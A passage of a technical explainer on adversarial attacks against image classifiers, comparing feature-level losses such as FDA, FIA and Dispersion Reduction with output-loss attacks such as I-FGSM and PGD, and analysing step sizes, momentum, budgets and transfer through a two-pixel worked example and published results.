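| Clean image | (10, 6) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8.5 |
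| Both attacks, step 1 | (9, 7) | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.125 |
| Feature attack, step 2 | (8, 6) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| I-FGSM, step 2 | (8, 8) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Both attacks change the label. The feature attack ends with the perturbation (−2, 0) and gives B a lead of 1, while I-FGSM ends with (−2, +2) and gives B a lead of 5. I-FGSM barely reduces the feature loss, from 8.5 on the clean image to 8. Each attack has found the best permitted image for its own loss. The example shows that minimising a feature loss can change the label by a smaller margin than the same budget allows. The weights were chosen for easy arithmetic, so the example cannot show which attack is stronger on a real network.

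### Why the gradient needs rescaling

The loop keeps only the signs of the gradient and discards its size, partly because the size depends heavily on the loss and the layer. For example, conv3.3 of VGG-16 has n = 802,816 (896²) activations. On its feature map, the gradient of the norm always has length 1, and the gradient of the standard deviation has length 1/√(n − 1), or about 1/896. The gradient of half the squared norm has length equal to the feature map's norm, which is 896 if the root-mean-square activation is 1. In that case, a raw gradient step on half the squared norm would move the pixels 896 times as far as a step on the norm, although both losses have the same minimum. A different layer has a different n, and the layers below it stretch or shrink the gradient further on its way to the pixels.

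The gradient's size also changes during a run. In the two-pixel example, the absolute values of the components of the feature loss's gradient add up to 6.5 at the first step and 1.25 at the second. The cross-entropy gradient grows almost sevenfold between the same two steps, because it is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that the distance between clean and attacked features ranged from about 0 to over 100 during multi-step attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The gradient of a squared-distance loss with respect to the features is proportional to that distance, so a step that was a fixed multiple of the gradient would be too small at the start or too large later.

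A raw step that is too large can prevent the attack from converging. In the example, subtracting the full gradient moves the pixels to (6.5, 9), which is clipped to (8, 8). The gradient there is (−2, 4), so the next step moves them to (10, 4), where the loss is 18 and the label is A again. The following step returns them to (8, 8), and they keep alternating between these two points. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on whether T is odd or even.

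On real networks the raw gradient is more often too small. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared signed and raw steps on the output loss, tuning the step size for each. The researchers needed to search only from 0.2ε to 2ε for signed steps, but tried values from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for raw steps because the gradient at the pixels is small.

Raw steps did nearly as well as signed steps once tuned. On three ImageNet networks with ε = 8, between 11.8 and 19.4 per cent of images were still correctly classified after seven signed steps, and between 12.3 and 21.8 per cent after seven raw steps. With ε = 4 the gaps were about half a percentage point, and raw steps were slightly stronger on one network. Taking the sign is therefore convenient but not essential, at least for the output loss. Its main advantage is that α is in the same units as the budget and keeps its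 meaning when the loss or the layer changes.

Signed steps also use more of the budget. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the colour values reached the limit after seven signed steps, compared with 59 per cent after seven raw ones. They think raw steps are weaker partly because clipping discards information about the gradient's size whenever a value reaches the limit. Their method keeps an unclipped running total of the raw steps and clips only the copy that goes into the network. On the same ImageNet networks, it matched or slightly beat signed steps.

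The drawback of the sign is that it distorts the direction of the step. With two pixels it allows only eight directions, as *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out, while the gradient can point anywhere. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) keeps the direction and rescales the gradient to the length of the signed step:

step = α · g · ‖sign(g)‖ / ‖g‖

In the example, the first such step downhill would reach about (8.93, 6.92) instead of (9, 7). Like the sign, this rule removes the effect of the loss's scale, but it moves pixels with large gradients further than α and pixels with small gradients less far.

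### Momentum and Adam

With momentum, the attack adds up gradients before taking the sign, so larger gradients would have more influence on the sum. FIA and the feature-momentum attack therefore divide each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, as MI-FGSM does.

Momentum can change the attack's path. In the example, the rescaled gradients of the first two steps are (0.54, −0.46) and (0.60, 0.40). With μ = 1 their sum is (1.14, −0.06), so the second pixel rises again and the attack reaches (8, 8), the end point of I-FGSM. The feature loss rises from 5.125 to 8. Two more steps bring the pixels to (8, 6), but the accumulated gradient moves them on to (8, 5) at the fifth step. If the attacker stopped after two steps, the momentum version would give B a lead of 5, even though it had done worse at minimising its own loss.

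Adam, the optimiser that many researchers use to train networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each colour value. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves each value by

−ℓ · m / √v

where ℓ is the learning rate. (The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies m and √v equally, so the scale cancels. On the first step m/√v is simply the sign of the gradient, and Adam takes the same step as I-FGSM with α = ℓ. After that, values whose gradient keeps its sign continue to move by roughly ℓ, and values whose gradient alternates move less.

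Tao and colleagues show that PGD becomes AdaGrad, an older optimiser, if it scales each gradient using the average of all past squared gradients instead of taking the gradient's sign. Adam uses a running average that gives early gradients less and less weight. With these adaptive rules, setting the step parameter to ε/T no longer guarantees that the perturbation stays within the budget, so the attack has to clip it.

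*Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch*, a notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox software library, includes both kinds of update for the guide-image loss. One variant takes up to 100 signed steps of 1/255 within a fixed budget. The other uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and replaces the hard constraint with an approximation.

The two papers on Dispersion Reduction give different update rules. The algorithm in the first, by Jia and colleagues, uses Adam with ℓ = 0.05 and decay rates of 0.98 for m and 0.99 for v. The algorithm in the later paper, by Lu and colleagues, subtracts the raw gradient with no step size, but their settings for attacking object detectors include α = 4 and 100 steps. They probably took signed steps of 4, since they used the same two settings for PGD and the other signed attacks. For their tests on Google's commercial vision service, they describe Adam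 with the earlier settings and report the same results as the first paper. Implementing the printed algorithm literally would produce a different attack, which would probably hardly change the image because the gradient at the features has length 1/896.

Part of Dispersion Reduction's advantage in the Google results may come from its optimiser. Its decay rate of 0.98 averages the gradient over roughly the last 50 steps, while the MI-FGSM attack in the same comparison uses a plain sum and takes the sign.

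## Why does lowering features change the predicted class?

Attacks that lower the norm or standard deviation of a feature map change the predicted label, even though neither measure includes a term for any class. The label changes only when another class's score exceeds the correct class's score. Shrinking every feature in the same proportion seldom causes this, and the limit on pixel changes leaves little room to do so. Within that limit, an attack can weaken some features much more than others and strengthen a few. Because each class score weights the features differently, these uneven changes can alter which score is highest.

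### The covariance argument

Lu and colleagues explain Dispersion Reduction with a simplified network in which the attacked features feed directly into the class scores. Each score is then a weighted sum of the features:

y_j = w_j · a + b_j

Here a holds the n features, w_j holds the weights of class j, and b_j is that class's bias. Write s for the standard deviation of the features and ā for their mean. A small gradient step that lowers s changes each feature to

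a′ᵢ = aᵢ − α · (aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1) · s)

The score of the correct class c therefore changes by

Δy_c = −α · Σᵢ w_cᵢ(aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1) · s) = −α · Cov(w_c, a) / s

In the last step, subtracting the average weight from every weight leaves the sum unchanged because the deviations aᵢ − ā sum to zero. The result is the covariance between the class's weights and the features. When features that are stronger than average tend to have larger than average weights for that class, this covariance is positive and the score of the correct class falls.

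The published formula, −2α√(n − 1) · Cov(w_c, a) / s, is too large by a factor of 2√(n − 1) because the paper's printed gradient is too large by that factor. However, Lu and colleagues also describe α as the magnitude of the change in the features. If α is the length of that change, the correct constant is √(n − 1), and the published one is too large only by a factor of 2. The sign is the same on either reading of α.

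A larger problem is that the covariance need not be positive. Lu and colleagues infer that w_c and a are "highly aligned" from the high score of the correct class, but the weighted sum has two parts:

w_c · a = (n − 1) · Cov(w_c, a) + n · w̄_c · ā

where w̄_c is the average weight. After a ReLU the mean feature ā is positive, so a class can score highly just because its weights are large on average. Take the features (0, 2, 4, 6) and a correct class with weights (1, 1, 1, 1). Its score is 12, but its covariance with the features is zero. Making the features uniform gives (3, 3, 3, 3) and leaves the score at 12. A rival with weights (0, 0, 0, 1) falls from 6 to 3, so the correct class ends with a bigger lead than before.

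### Why a lower score is not yet a new label

The label depends on the lead of the correct class over each rival j. For a small step, that lead changes by

Δ(y_c − y_j) = −α · (Cov(w_c, a) − Cov(w_j, a)) / s

The correct class's lead over a rival shrinks only if the correct class has the larger covariance. Its score can fall without shrinking the lead, because the rival's score may fall faster.

Larger changes are also easy to follow in this simplified network. If the features could move freely, lowering their standard deviation would take them in a straight line towards their common mean:

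a′ᵢ = (1 − t) · aᵢ + t · ā

with t rising from 0 to 1. Each score would become

y_j = (1 − t) · (w_j · a) + t · ā · Σᵢ w_jᵢ + b_j

At t = 1 the first term disappears, so the image affects the scores only through the mean ā. The predicted class then depends on the sums of the weights and on the biases.

Lowering the norm would instead multiply every feature by a factor r that falls from 1 towards 0, giving y_j = r · (w_j · a) + b_j. If all the biases are equal, the ranking stays the same for every r above zero. The scores get closer together and the network becomes less confident, but the label doesn't change.

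The two-pixel network from the worked example shows both cases. Its features are (4, 1), and its scores are a₁ for class A and a₂ + 1 for class B.

| Change to the features | Features | Score A | Score B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 4 | 2 | A |
| Scaled to a half | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Scaled to a quarter | (1, 0.25) | 1 | 1.25 | B |
| Flattened halfway, t = 0.5 | (3.25, 1.75) | 3.25 | 2.75 | A |
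| Flattened completely, t = 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | B |

With scaling, A scores 4r and B scores r + 1, so the label changes once r falls below 1/3. With flattening, A scores 4 − 1.5t and B scores 2 + 1.5t, so the label changes once t exceeds 2/3. In both cases, the label changes because the difference between the features shrinks from 3 to less than 1, and B's bias of 1 then exceeds it.

Without that bias, neither change would give B the higher score. Scaling would keep A at four times B, and complete flattening would make the scores equal. Even without a bias, flattening can change the label if the classes have different total weights. If B scored 2a₂, the clean scores would again be 4 and 2, but complete flattening would give A 2.5 and B 5, and the label would change at t = 4/9. Scaling would still never change the label.

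### What the later layers add

Lu and colleagues attack VGG-16 at conv3.3, which has nine more layers of weights above it. These layers are exactly linear as long as the same ReLUs stay active and max-pooling selects the same inputs. The covariance formula then applies to a small step if w_c is the vector of derivatives of the correct class's score with respect to the conv3.3 features. Larger changes switch ReLUs on and off, which alters those derivatives, so the linear formulas no longer hold.

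A ReLU satisfies ReLU(r · z) = r · ReLU(z) for any positive r, and max-pooling has the same property. Without biases, halving every activation at conv3.3 would therefore halve all 1,000 class scores and leave their order unchanged. With biases, the image's contribution shrinks while the biases stay the same size, so with strong enough shrinking the biases would determine the label.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that features in a network's later layers tended to shrink as its inputs became more unusual, for example through rotation or noise. They also calculated what small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would output if the signal reaching the last layers were zero, so that only the biases determined the output. The result closely matched the best prediction that ignores the image, which for a classifier is the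 share of each class in the training data.

ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so a classifier whose features were all reduced to zero should give nearly equal probabilities to all 1,000 classes. Small differences between the biases would then determine the label, which would be the same for every image. If feature-minimising attacks worked this way, attacked photographs of very different things would drift towards the same few labels, with low confidence. Kang and colleagues found this drift on eight datasets, but list adversarial inputs among the exceptions. Loss of feature signal could therefore cause a wrong label, but it is probably not the usual cause.

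### The budget forces features to change direction

A pixel budget limits how far an attack can shrink all features by the same factor. In the two-pixel network, multiplying both features by r requires multiplying both pixels by r. The clean image is (10, 6) and the budget is 2, so r cannot go below 0.8. At r = 0.8, A still leads by 3.2 to 1.8. Scaling changes the label only if r is below 1/3, which requires an image darker than (3.3, 2).

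The attack on the norm changes the label anyway. It ends at the pixels (8, 6), where the features are (2, 2) and their norm is 69 per cent of its original value. If each feature had shrunk to that same percentage, A would still have won by 2.7 to 1.7. B wins because the features have changed direction, with the first halving and the second doubling.

Similar limits apply to photographs. Most ImageNet classifiers subtract an average colour from the pixels before the first layer. In a network without biases, reducing the whole photograph's contrast around that average would shrink all the features by the same proportion. But with ε = 16, a value 100 levels from the average can move only 16 per cent of the way towards it. To reduce the feature loss further, the attack has to add patterns that cancel some filter responses, and these patterns also excite other filters. Because there are 999 other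 classes, a large change in the feature vector's direction is likely to favour at least one of them, even though the loss does not target any particular one.

### How far the features turn

Cosine distance ignores length, so it is zero if an attack shrinks all features evenly. Ganeshan and colleagues measured distances above zero for FDA, which shows that the attack does more than shrink them all evenly. *Supplementary for FDA* extends the comparison to five networks and three budgets. The table gives the distances between clean and attacked features just before the classification layer, for ε = 8 and ten steps. These features come after a ReLU and cannot be negative, so the largest possible distance is 1.

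| Network | PGD against the predicted class | PGD against the lead over the runner-up | PGD towards the least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| PNASNet | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

On VGG-16, FDA leaves the features with almost no overlap with the clean ones, but on the two Inception networks it changes their direction barely more than PGD does. At ε = 16 with 20 steps, PGD towards the least likely class changes their direction more than FDA does on Inception-ResNet-v2 (0.54 against 0.50) and PNASNet (0.87 against 0.85). However, FDA causes a larger average shift in the rank order of the activations in all 15 combinations of network and budget.

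An attack can change the predicted class without changing the features as much as FDA does. All four attacks change more than 95 per cent of labels at ε = 8, including the PGD variant that moves ResNet-152's features a distance of only 0.37. That variant directly reduces the top class's lead, so it can concentrate the perturbation on the few directions in feature space that separate the top classes. FDA changes the features much more, without targeting a particular competing class. Its larger distances are evidence that it damages more of the representation, but not that the extra damage is needed to change the label.

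### What feature inversion shows

Feature inversion shows what remains in the features of an attacked image x′ by finding the image z that minimises

‖f_k(z) − f_k(x′)‖₂² + λ · R(z)

The term R penalises unnatural-looking images, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z looks like the original photograph, the features still contain enough information to reconstruct it.

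Ganeshan and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of several VGG-16 layers. After a PGD attack towards the least likely class, the reconstructions resembled those from the clean features at every layer shown. After FDA, reconstructions from the early layers were still recognisable, but those from the later layers lost the content of the photograph.

These pictures cover only a few examples, and the inversion method affects how they look. Many different images produce nearly the same deep features, and a plain search tends to return fine-grained noise. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore strengthen the coarse patterns in the gradient at each step of the search. They do this for both clean and attacked features, so comparing the resulting pictures is more informative than looking at any one alone.

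On VGG-16, one variant of PGD moves the features before the classification layer by a cosine distance of 0.81, yet inverting the features of the last convolutional layer can still recover the photograph. One explanation is that most of the change happens in the fully connected layers above that layer. Measurements on other networks also suggest that output-loss attacks change features mostly in the later layers.

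### How the disruption grows through the layers

The budget limits the change to the pixels but does not directly limit the change to the features. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes how the perturbation grows as an attacked image passes through a network. Feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 show strong activations in irrelevant parts of the image, and these can overwhelm the activations from the real object.

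A perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compares FGSM perturbations with random ones of the same magnitude in a residual network. The FGSM perturbations grew faster, and in the third stage the random ones shrank while the FGSM ones grew sharply towards the end. At that point the network had fewer directions along which a perturbation could grow, but the FGSM perturbation lay close to the direction that the final block stretches most.

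*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth on twelve combinations of dataset and network, some of them using ImageNet. For each layer, the researchers divided the average squared change in the features by the corresponding change in the layer before, and set a limit for this ratio using harmless changes such as cropping and flipping. On average, 87.5 per cent of attacked images exceeded the limit in at least one layer, against 3.6 per cent of harmlessly altered ones. The largest ratio made up about 70 per cent of the sum of all the ratios. The growth is therefore concentrated in a few layers, at least for the output-loss attacks tested. These measurements did not include feature losses.

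ReLUs may contribute to the growth. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports that a ratio measuring how strongly neurons react to an attack rises at each ReLU and falls at each convolution. A ReLU cannot move two activations further apart, so the ratio must rise without an increase in the absolute change.

Attacks on features and attacks on the output affect different layers most. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* measures this with small classifiers that estimate, from the features at each layer, the probability that the image belongs to a given class. For a targeted attack, "disruption" at a layer is the rise in the estimated probability of the target class. Output-loss attacks caused most of their disruption in the last layers of the source network. Attacks on early layers disrupted those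 layers most and had less effect on the target-class probability in later layers, yet they still caused many errors. The perturbation evidently grew as it passed through the later layers, but did not keep pointing towards the target class.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, found the same pattern with a ResNet-50 as source and ε = 16. Their attack on one intermediate layer caused high disruption in the middle of the network, but much less in the last few layers. Adding a cross-entropy term for the target class restored the disruption there. Even without that term, the attack caused a DenseNet-121 that supplied no gradients to misclassify 90 per cent of images, but only 19 per cent were classified as the target class. Disrupting features can therefore stop the correct class from ranking first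 without determining which class replaces it.

However, disruption in one layer does not always spread to others. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 adapted to CIFAR-10, with a separate linear classifier on each layer. Attacks that fooled the early layers did not fool the middle or late ones, and attacks on the middle layers did not fool the early or late ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a perturbation only has to disturb some layer for the rest of the network to amplify the disturbance.

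The attacks' different aims may explain part of the conflict. Fooling a linear classifier at one layer may require only a small shift across its boundary, which need not affect later layers. Dispersion Reduction is meant to remove the contrast from a whole feature map, and Lu and colleagues show an example in which lowering the contrast at conv3.3 of VGG-16 also distorts the features at conv5.3. The tests also differ in their number of classes. A disturbance not aimed at any class can succeed by producing any of 999 wrong labels on ImageNet, but only nine on CIFAR-10.

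## How do step size, iteration count and budget change the result?

Each signed step moves a colour value by α, so T steps can move it at most T·α from its starting point. The attack can therefore use its whole budget ε only if T·α is at least ε. For example, five steps of 1 with ε = 16 leave every value within 5 of the original, as if the budget had been 5. Raising T·α above ε lets a value change direction during the run and still reach the limit.

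### How much of the budget an attack uses

With the common step size α = ε/T, T steps can move a pixel value by at most the budget ε. For ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a value reaches that limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If one step goes the other way, the value ends 12.8 from the original, and if two do, it ends 9.6 away. If the signs were random, a typical value would end about 5 away.

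PGD starts from a random point, so it needs more reach (step size times number of steps) than an attack that starts from the clean image. With ε = 16, PGD may start a value at −16 when the loss gradient pushes it towards +16, a distance of 32. If the reach is only ε, a value that starts on the wrong side of its clean value cannot get to the limit it is moving towards, and on average half of the values start on the wrong side. Tao and colleagues used a reach of ε when they ran PGD on a ResNet-34, with ε = 8 and ten steps of 0.8. The ResNet-34 misclassified 98.7 per cent of the images, against 99.6 per cent for I-FGSM, and the transformer Swin misclassified 12.2 per cent, against 13.5 per cent. The short reach may explain part of these small gaps.

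Equal budgets therefore do not guarantee equal perturbations. Tao and colleagues also measured the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features an Inception network computes for the altered images and for the originals. A higher FID means a larger difference. All the attacks used the same budget ε, iteration count T and step size α.

| Attack on ResNet-34, ε = 8, T = 10 | FID | Success rate on Swin |
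|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.7 | 13.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 30.3 | 26.0% |
| NCS, a newer momentum attack | 60.7 | 49.5% |

Momentum makes successive steps move in the same direction more often, so more values probably end near the limit. Some of the transfer that papers credit to a better search direction may come from using more of the permitted change. The relation is not strict, since ANDA, another attack in the same comparison, had a higher FID than NCS (78.8) but a lower success rate on Swin (44.1 per cent).

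### The two-pixel example with other step sizes

The outcome of the two-pixel attack on the feature norm depends on the step size α and the iteration count T. The clean image is (10, 6), the budget is 2, and the lowest loss within the budget is 4, at (8, 6).

| α | T | T·α | Final pixels | Feature loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | (9, 7) | 5.125 | B |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | (8, 6) | 4 | B |
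| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | (8, 6.4) | 4.16 | B |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | (8, 6) | 4 | B |
| 2/3 | 3 | 2 | (9.33, 6.67) | 5.56 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | (8, 6) | 4 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | (8, 8) | 8 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | (10, 6) | 8.5 | A |

Two steps of 0.5 stop at 5.125 because their combined length is too short to reach the minimum. Two steps of 1 or four steps of 0.5 reach it.

A little extra reach helps when a pixel has to reverse direction. With steps of 0.4, the second pixel rises from 6 to 7.2 and then has to come back down. Five steps have a reach of exactly 2 but leave it at 6.4, and a sixth step brings it to 6.

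With α = 2, the first step goes to (8, 8), where the loss is 8. The gradient there sends the second step back to the clean image, where the loss is 8.5. The attack keeps alternating between these two points, so the label is wrong only when T is odd. Steps of 2/3 fail less obviously. From the second step onwards, the loss alternates between 5.39 and 5.56, however long the attack runs. Steps of 0.5 and 1 both get near the minimum, but steps of 2/3 never do, even though the label stays wrong.

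This happens because a signed step does not shrink as the gradient gets smaller. A simple remedy is to shrink α during the run. If the attack starts with α = 2 and halves it after every step, the loss falls from 8 to 5.125, 4.53, 4.26 and 4.13, then approaches 4.

Tao and colleagues raise the same objection to signed steps in general. Their method, AdaMI, scales the accumulated gradient by a running average of its past squares and uses a step parameter proportional to 1/√t at iteration t. They prove that the average of its iterates converges when the attack maximises a concave function. A classifier's loss isn't necessarily concave, but they argue that concavity is a fair approximation within a small budget.

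Better step-size schedules bring modest gains in success rate. In tests, AdaMI raised the loss faster than MI-FGSM, but its success rate on Inception-v3 was only 38.4 per cent, against 36.8 for MI-FGSM. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size according to its progress, reached 20.8 per cent on the same model, against 20.5 for ordinary PGD. All of these attacks used the output loss, so the results do not show how much a better schedule would help a feature loss.

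Tao and colleagues also point out that setting the step size to α = ε/T forces the attacker to choose T in advance, because a run planned for ten steps has used at most half its budget after five. Comparing T = 10 with T = 20 therefore requires a new run with steps half as large, and any difference in the result could come from either the number of steps or their size.

### Published recipes

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues gave an early rule for I-FGSM, with α = 1 and T = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε). For ε up to 16, the steps can add up to 1.25ε, a quarter more than the minimum needed to reach the perturbation limit ε. For larger ε, they can add up to ε + 4.

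| Recipe | ε | T | α | T·α | Reach ÷ ε | Follows the early rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 | Yes |
| FDA | 8 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 | Yes |
| FDA | 8 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.25 | No |
| FDA | 16 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 1.25 | No |
| FIA | 16 | 10 | 1.6 | 16 | 1 | No |
| Dispersion Reduction | 16 | 100 | 4 | 400 | 25 | No |
| PGD and MI-FGSM, as first run against Dispersion Reduction | 16 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | Yes |
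| 2026 benchmark, untargeted | 16 | 10 | 1.6 | 16 | 1 | No |
| 2026 benchmark, targeted | 16 | 300 | 1.6 | 480 | 30 | No |

In all four cases, FDA keeps the same maximum total movement as the rule (the number of steps times the step size), even where Ganeshan and colleagues halve the number of steps and double their size. They describe their third setting as the amount by which the perturbation's limit grows at each iteration. This is equivalent to a step size, because t steps of size α can move a value by at most tα.

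In FIA, the step size α times the iteration count T equals the budget ε, so a pixel can reach the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Wang and colleagues use momentum, which makes reversals less common. Their experiments vary the layer, the number of masked copies and the share of pixels dropped from each, but keep ε, T and α fixed. These settings may suit FIA well, but the experiments don't test this.

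Dispersion Reduction, at the other extreme, uses α = 4. A pixel value can reach the limit in four steps and cross from one limit to the other in eight, which leaves more than 90 steps for corrections. The attack probably takes signed steps, so each correction moves the value by a quarter of the budget. A value that starts at 100 can then only end at 84, 88, 92 and so on up to 116, and the attack may keep circling the minimum, as in the two-pixel example.

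The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the same step size, iteration count and budget for every untargeted attack, including 17 that change the loss, mostly to a feature loss. This removes one source of unfairness but may put losses that need more steps or larger changes to the image at a disadvantage. The benchmark allows 300 steps for targeted attacks.

Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the attacked images in a standard format before testing them. Saving rounds pixel values to whole numbers, which alters images made with steps of 1.6 but not those made with whole-number steps. The rounding changes each value by at most half a level, which matters little when ε = 16. But with ε = 4 and ten steps of 0.4, rounding undoes the change to any value that has moved by a single step.

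### How much tuning alone can change

Lu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that these settings can matter as much as the loss. They made perturbations on ImageNet classifiers and tested them on object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when the attack is stronger. The budget was 16 throughout.

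PGD was first run with a step size of α = 1 for T = 20 iterations. With VGG-16 as the source model, it reduced the detector YOLOv3 to an mAP of 33.5 on COCO, a standard set of photographs for object detection. With Dispersion Reduction's settings, α = 4 and T = 100, PGD reduced the mAP to 21.6, compared with 19.8 for Dispersion Reduction. Most of Dispersion Reduction's apparent advantage over PGD on this detector therefore came from the settings. MI-FGSM with the same settings did slightly better than Dispersion Reduction, at 19.0.

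YOLOv3 is a favourable case for the older attacks. Averaging the COCO scores of all five detectors gives a fairer picture:

| Attack | Source VGG-16 | Source Inception-v3 | Source ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 1, T = 20 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 21.4 |
| PGD, α = 4, T = 100 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 13.8 |
| MI-FGSM, α = 1, T = 20 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 18.2 |
| MI-FGSM, α = 4, T = 100 | 8.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| Dispersion Reduction, α = 4, T = 100 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 7.9 |

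Using the same settings for PGD and Dispersion Reduction removes three quarters of the gap between them when VGG-16 is the source model, and a little over half when either of the other two is the source. The remaining gap is better evidence of the feature loss's own effect than the original gap.

Lu and colleagues retuned four output-loss attacks in this way, including DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and TI-DIM, which also smooths the gradient. Across three sources, five detectors and two image sets, the new settings made the attack stronger in 119 of 120 comparisons. In the exception, which is probably a misprint, DIM's score on Mask R-CNN rises from 27.7 to 44.6 on one image set, while on the other it falls from 16.3 to 13.8.

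The retuning changed α and T together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The original settings gave PGD, MI-FGSM and DIM a reach (α × T) of 20, barely more than the budget. TI-DIM started with α = 1.6 and had a reach of 32. The new settings give all four attacks a reach of 400. Running α = 4 with T = 20 and α = 1 with T = 100 would separate the effect of larger steps from that of more steps.

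### Do more steps hurt transfer?

Lu and colleagues also tested the iteration count, comparing 20, 100 and 500 steps on four object detectors. They found that transfer did not fall with more steps for any attack, including PGD and MI-FGSM. Dispersion Reduction with 20 steps did more damage than any of the output-loss attacks with 500. If α was 4, as in their main experiments, even 20 steps would add up to five times the budget. Every run could then use the whole budget, so the test would measure the value of extra corrections.

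Their result conflicts with an older finding about classifiers. Naseer and colleagues had seen I-FGSM perturbations transfer less well from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as the number of iterations grew. The usual explanation is overfitting to the source model. Wang and colleagues also give it for their 2026 results, in which ten steps of I-FGSM transfer worse than the single step of FGSM:

| Target (source ResNet-50, ε = 16) | FGSM, one step of 16 | I-FGSM, ten steps of 1.6 |
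|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |

FGSM and I-FGSM differ in more than the number of steps. FGSM moves nearly every colour value by the full 16, whereas I-FGSM with steps of 1.6 does so only where the gradient never changes sign. The FGSM perturbation is therefore larger on average, which could account for some of its better transfer. Naseer and colleagues observed that the perturbation becomes less effective on other networks as the run continues. If so, overfitting must also play some part, because extra steps at a fixed α do not reduce how far each colour value can move.

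Results from other output-loss attacks also suggest that small steps are partly responsible for weak transfer. The patch-wise method PI-FGSM multiplies the usual step ε/T by a factor β and spreads any excess over the budget to neighbouring pixels. In the FIA experiments β and T were both 10, so each step was as large as the whole budget. With Inception-v3 as the source, PI-FGSM succeeded on VGG-16 61.6 per cent of the time, against 38.6 for MI-FGSM, though its white-box success rate was slightly lower, at 97.9 per cent against 100. The spreading also changes the pattern of the perturbation, so the larger steps may explain only part of the gain in transfer.

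GI-FGSM takes several large steps to build up momentum before starting the actual attack. In the 2026 benchmark, its perturbations computed on ResNet-50 succeeded against VGG-16 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.9 per cent for MI-FGSM. GI-FGSM transfers better even though it computes more gradients on the source model, so more computation on the source does not necessarily mean more overfitting.

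Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since they saw no overfitting when perturbations moved from classifiers to detectors. This is plausible because a detector shares low-level features with a classifier but not its output layer. The loss function cannot fully explain the difference, since their output-loss attacks did not overfit either, and momentum cannot, since PGD has none. Step size could also contribute. Running I-FGSM with one fixed α for 10, 20, 100 and 500 steps, and testing the same images on both classifiers and detectors, would help to decide between task and step size.

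A feature loss may have an advantage in long runs because it directly maximises the feature distance, which Naseer and colleagues saw shrink in long runs of I-FGSM. The attack could still overfit by increasing the distance along directions that affect only the source model.

### What a larger budget adds

A larger budget ε can't increase the lowest achievable feature loss, because every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. But a lower feature loss doesn't necessarily increase the wrong class's margin over the other classes, as the two-pixel example shows.

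The table shows the best result each attack could achieve in that example at four budgets, given enough small steps. B's lead is B's score minus A's, so the label is wrong when the lead is positive.

| ε | Lowest feature loss | B's lead at that point | B's lead after I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.03 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 5.06 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 8 |

The feature attack and I-FGSM make the same change until the budget ε reaches about 0.86, and both make the label wrong once ε exceeds about 0.57. Above 0.86, the feature attack minimises its loss by making the two features equal and shrinking them together. This keeps B's lead at exactly 1, the size of its bias, however large the budget becomes, while I-FGSM uses the extra budget to increase that lead.

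A real network has far more features, so this exact plateau is unlikely. But the example shows why an attacker can't use the drop in feature loss to measure how strongly the network favours the wrong class.

White-box success rates on ordinary classifiers are already close to 100 per cent at small budgets, so a larger budget can raise them only slightly. With ε = 4 and five steps, FDA changes more than 97 per cent of labels on each of five networks. Success rates have more room to rise on harder targets. When Ganeshan and colleagues doubled both ε and T against one adversarially trained network, FDA's fooling rate rose from 80 to 94 per cent.

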